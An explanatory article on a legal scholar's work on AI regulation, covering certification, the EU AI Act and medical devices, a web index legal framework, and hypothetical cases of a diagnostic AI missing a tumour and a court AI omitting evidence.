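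Wendland returned to the subject in a podcast for Arqus, an alliance of European universities. The topics listed in Arqus' announcement, *Should artificial intelligence decide over human intellect?* (2024), include how legal systems are coping with AI at work and how companies can prepare, but the announcement doesn't give his answers.

The University of Graz had already used nearly the same question as the title of its 2022 profile. The university wrote in it that Wendland's research should help people take complex decisions with AI "almost risk-free". This is hard to reconcile with his warning about liability traps a few months earlier, but it makes more sense if it refers to the directors' legal risk. If there were recognised standards for using AI forecasts, directors who followed them could make a bad purchase without having to compensate the company, although the company would still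 have lost the money. The 2023 chapter found that reliable standards of this kind were missing and called for common industry standards as a basis for certification.

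## Work at Oldenburg on the AI Act, certification and fundamental rights

Wendland has continued to work on certification since leaving Graz. According to the University of Oldenburg, he is working with international partners to develop a "360-degree certification procedure" for AI systems. It focuses on how organisations can lawfully and securely automate decisions, use everyday tools such as ChatGPT, and rely on systems that support human decisions.

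The university doesn't name the partners or say who would examine a system and against which criteria. The name probably goes back to Austria, where the University of Graz described his research as taking a "360° perspective" that included law, economics, psychology, ethics, social science and theology. If the certification is equally broad, an examiner might check whether staff trust a system too readily as well as whether it handles personal data lawfully.

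No criteria or results from the project appear to be public. The closest text is a 2023 chapter by Wendland and colleagues whose title begins *Zertifizierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("certification of artificial intelligence"). It calls for the standards that a certificate would need. Wendland also discussed how to set standards for AI in a podcast for the University of Graz, and compared AI to human intuition. People often can't explain a hunch either, but we trust an experienced doctor's hunches because earlier ones turned out to be right. By that reasoning, a certificate should depend more on how well a system has performed in tests than on how well its outputs can be explained.

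### The Digital Transformation Lab

Wendland heads the Digital Transformation Lab, which would be an obvious place to try out such a procedure, although the University of Oldenburg doesn't link the two. The university describes the lab as a secure environment where researchers develop, test and legally assess AI applications, digital processes and rules for governing them.

The University of Oldenburg's *Team* page lists four people on the chair's legal team and three specialists who run, train and fine-tune AI models. A lawyer who wants to know whether a system leaks personal data can therefore ask one of the specialists to try to extract some.

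But a lab that builds AI systems should not certify its own. The AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems to be independent of the provider, and a voluntary certificate would need a similar rule to be credible. The lab could develop the tests and have someone else apply them to its systems.

### What certification could add to the conformity assessment

For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. For a medical device that already needs outside approval, an independent organisation called a notified body does it. In both cases, the assessor mainly checks whether the provider has built and documented the system as the Act requires, rather than how well a particular customer will use it.

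Suppose a city's housing office gives its staff a chatbot for drafting letters to tenants. This use isn't high-risk, so it doesn't require a conformity assessment. But an employee could paste a tenant's medical records into the chatbot, or send a letter with the wrong deadline for an objection. A broader certification could check what staff may enter, who reads the drafts, and how the office corrects mistakes.

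If the office later uses the chatbot to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, the use becomes high-risk. The Act treats a customer who changes a system's purpose in this way as the provider, so the city would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself. Before using the system, it would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the system might harm and what they could do about it. An examiner who looked at the office's actual work might notice the change before the city did.

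Certificates can also help people who cannot judge a system themselves. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (Heß, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems to lifts and jars of baby food, whose safety consumers can hardly assess on their own. But someone who sees a lift's certificate knows roughly what the inspector checked. A "360-degree" seal could suggest that someone had checked everything, and a good result on data protection could hide a poor one on accuracy. Publishing a separate result for each criterion would be more useful than a single seal.

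A voluntary certificate could serve as evidence of care, though it would not replace the conformity assessment or protect its holder from liability. The directors who relied on an AI forecast to buy a competitor would have a better defence if an independent examiner had tested the same version of the system on earlier mergers. Certificates issued by notified bodies under the Act last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Chatbot providers replace their models much more often than that, so for tools like ChatGPT it would make more sense to certify how an organisation uses them than to certify the model.

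### Checking a web index against many laws

Wendland's work on web search better shows how he might check one system against many laws. He led LISA, a legal project within OpenWebSearch.eu, which is building an open European index of the web for search engines and other services. As OpenWebSearch.eu's *Project LISA* explains, the index collects pages from servers around the world and runs on computers in several EU countries, so the first task was to determine which law applies. The team then had to identify and score the legal risks and draft rules for dealing with them.

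*A Legal Framework for the Development and Operation of an Open Web Search Index* (Wendland, 2026) includes a table of applicable laws, a risk register and policies on illegal content, data protection, ownership and sharing. If the operator has to remove a page, for example, the removal must also reach those who have already received a copy of the index. The framework also provides for audits. A certification procedure could follow the same steps, but a certificate requires an outsider's judgement, whereas LISA was advice to an operator.

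Wendland and his team presented LISA at a symposium near Munich in October 2024, together with NordLink, which connects Oldenburg's computing cluster to the index. Jorge Marx Gómez, not Wendland, heads NordLink, according to the University of Oldenburg's *NordLink (A Northern Europe Federated Open Web Search Data Center)* page.

### A diagnostic system after the sandbox

Wendland's lecture "Beyond the Sandbox", announced for 28 October 2025 at the Medical University of Graz, was about bringing medical AI into hospitals under the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The University of Oldenburg's announcement lists risk classification, data quality, transparency and continuous operation among the lecture's topics, but does not give his positions on them. The following analysis applies both laws, using the 2024 text of the AI Act, to the system that missed the patient's tumour.

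A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new system for a limited time in a controlled setting, under an authority's supervision. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaches of the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone the trial injures. At the end it receives a report it can use in the conformity assessment. In Germany, two start-ups tested medical AI in a similar setting, and several authorities used the findings to write guidance for manufacturers, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in medical devices*. Austria had no national sandbox specifically for AI in 2025, as Strahberger and Sesztak (2025) note in *Healthcare AI 2025*, a legal guide published by Chambers.

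The first step is **classification**. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, according to a June talk by the German medical technology association BVMed (2026). Software that informs diagnosis is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in III, the highest class, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed tumour could do that, although the manufacturer might argue for a lower class because a radiologist also reads every scan. In any of these classes, a notified body has to approve the system, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

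The AI Act adds most through its rules on data quality. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, points out that biased training data and opaque decisions don't fit easily into that kind of assessment. Under the AI Act, the training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients and setting for which the manufacturer intends the system. If the hospital uses a common type of scanner that hardly appears in the data, the manufacturer should find the gap, even if the system scores well on average, and either fill it or tell hospitals not to use the system with that scanner.

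The Act's transparency rules mainly serve the hospital. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, when it is likely to fail and how staff should supervise it. The manufacturer must also design the system so that its users can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The patient gets much less, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers uses on the Act's high-risk list and not systems like hers, which are high-risk because they are medical devices. She would have to rely on medical law or data protection law to find out more.

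**Monitoring in use** is harder for a diagnostic system than for a machine that visibly breaks down, because nobody notices a missed tumour at the time. The manufacturer has to collect performance data after the sale, and the hospital has to watch for problems and report them. To find misses, someone has to compare the system's results with later diagnoses. Logs help, but the Act requires keeping them for only six months, or longer where the system's purpose calls for it. The patient's tumour was found after a year, by which time a hospital that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted the record of her scan.

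If an AI system keeps learning, the AI Act lets its manufacturer plan certain changes in advance, so that they don't require a new assessment each time. But such systems conflict with the Medical Device Regulation's requirement of fixed intended performance, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), and Austrian regulators were still working out how to monitor and recertify them. A manufacturer that wants to sell soon would do better to freeze the system and release tested updates.

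BVMed's talk also raised the question of whether the two laws mean double checks or useful overlap. In principle they overlap a good deal, since the manufacturer can use one set of technical documents and the notified body can check both sets of requirements in one procedure. For medical devices, the AI Act also requires separate reports of serious incidents only when fundamental rights are breached, because the device rules already cover injuries. The extra work is mainly in data and human oversight, where the AI Act requires more than the device rules do.

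### When the duties start

The Medical Device Regulation already applies, but most of the AI Act duties described above do not yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When Wendland was due to speak in Graz, the date for medical devices was still August 2027.

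These duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission also proposed in December 2025 that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, so manufacturers can't be sure the 2028 date will affect them.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the new product liability rules, a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. Until August 2028, a patient can base this presumption on a breach of the device rules, but not on a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data, which won't yet be mandatory for her system.

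### Wendland's position on the AI Act

Wendland teaches the Act's risk-based design, but no text has turned up in which he criticises it. The University of Oldenburg's *AI law* page describes a course by Wendland and the lawyer Vera Rüscher on the Act's risk classes and the duties of providers, operators, importers and distributors. The course also covers discrimination, data protection, freedom of expression and liability for autonomous systems. Its description shows which parts of the law he considers important for practice, but not whether he agrees with how the legislators divided the risk classes.

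There is also no confirmed contribution by Wendland to a commentary on the Act. He did not contribute to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, because Finck (2026) is its sole author. Readers might wrongly connect him with *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) because the Vienna professor Wendehorst, who edited it with Martini, has a similar name.

### AI in a courtroom

On 2 December 2024, judges, officials and other experts discussed how AI is changing the courts at the third Global Forum on Enforcement in Strasbourg, hosted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. On Wendland's chair page, the University of Oldenburg lists as "key takeaways" that AI in the justice system needs established legal standards, ethical principles and institutional safeguards. The university doesn't say who drew these conclusions or what part Wendland played, so they can't be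 attributed to him.

Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. She replies that she withheld part of it because of mould, and attaches forty photographs. The court uses an AI system to summarise the file and draft a judgment. The summary leaves out the mould, and the draft orders her eviction.

The German constitution gives her the right to be heard, so the judge must consider her argument about the mould. A judge who signs the draft without opening the file has not done that, even if the result is correct. She can appeal or, if she can't, ask the same court to reopen the case because it ignored her argument. The AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027. It also covers similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution, which could include some tools for the mediators Wendland wrote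 about in his doctorate.

Ethical principles would matter where the law leaves the court a choice. The system might predict from her address that she is unlikely to pay in future. Even if such predictions were often right, the court should not judge her by what her neighbours have done. It should also tell both sides that it used AI, so that their lawyers know to check the summary against the file.

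Institutional safeguards have to work even when the judge has twenty other cases. The court could require every summary to link to the pages it relies on and list the documents it leaves out, which would make the missing photographs easy to spot. Someone independent of the supplier could regularly compare a sample of summaries with the full files. Judges would also need enough time to reject a draft, and court managers should not count a rejection against them. If managers halved the time for each case because the system had already summarized the file, the judge would be in the same position as the hurried radiologist.
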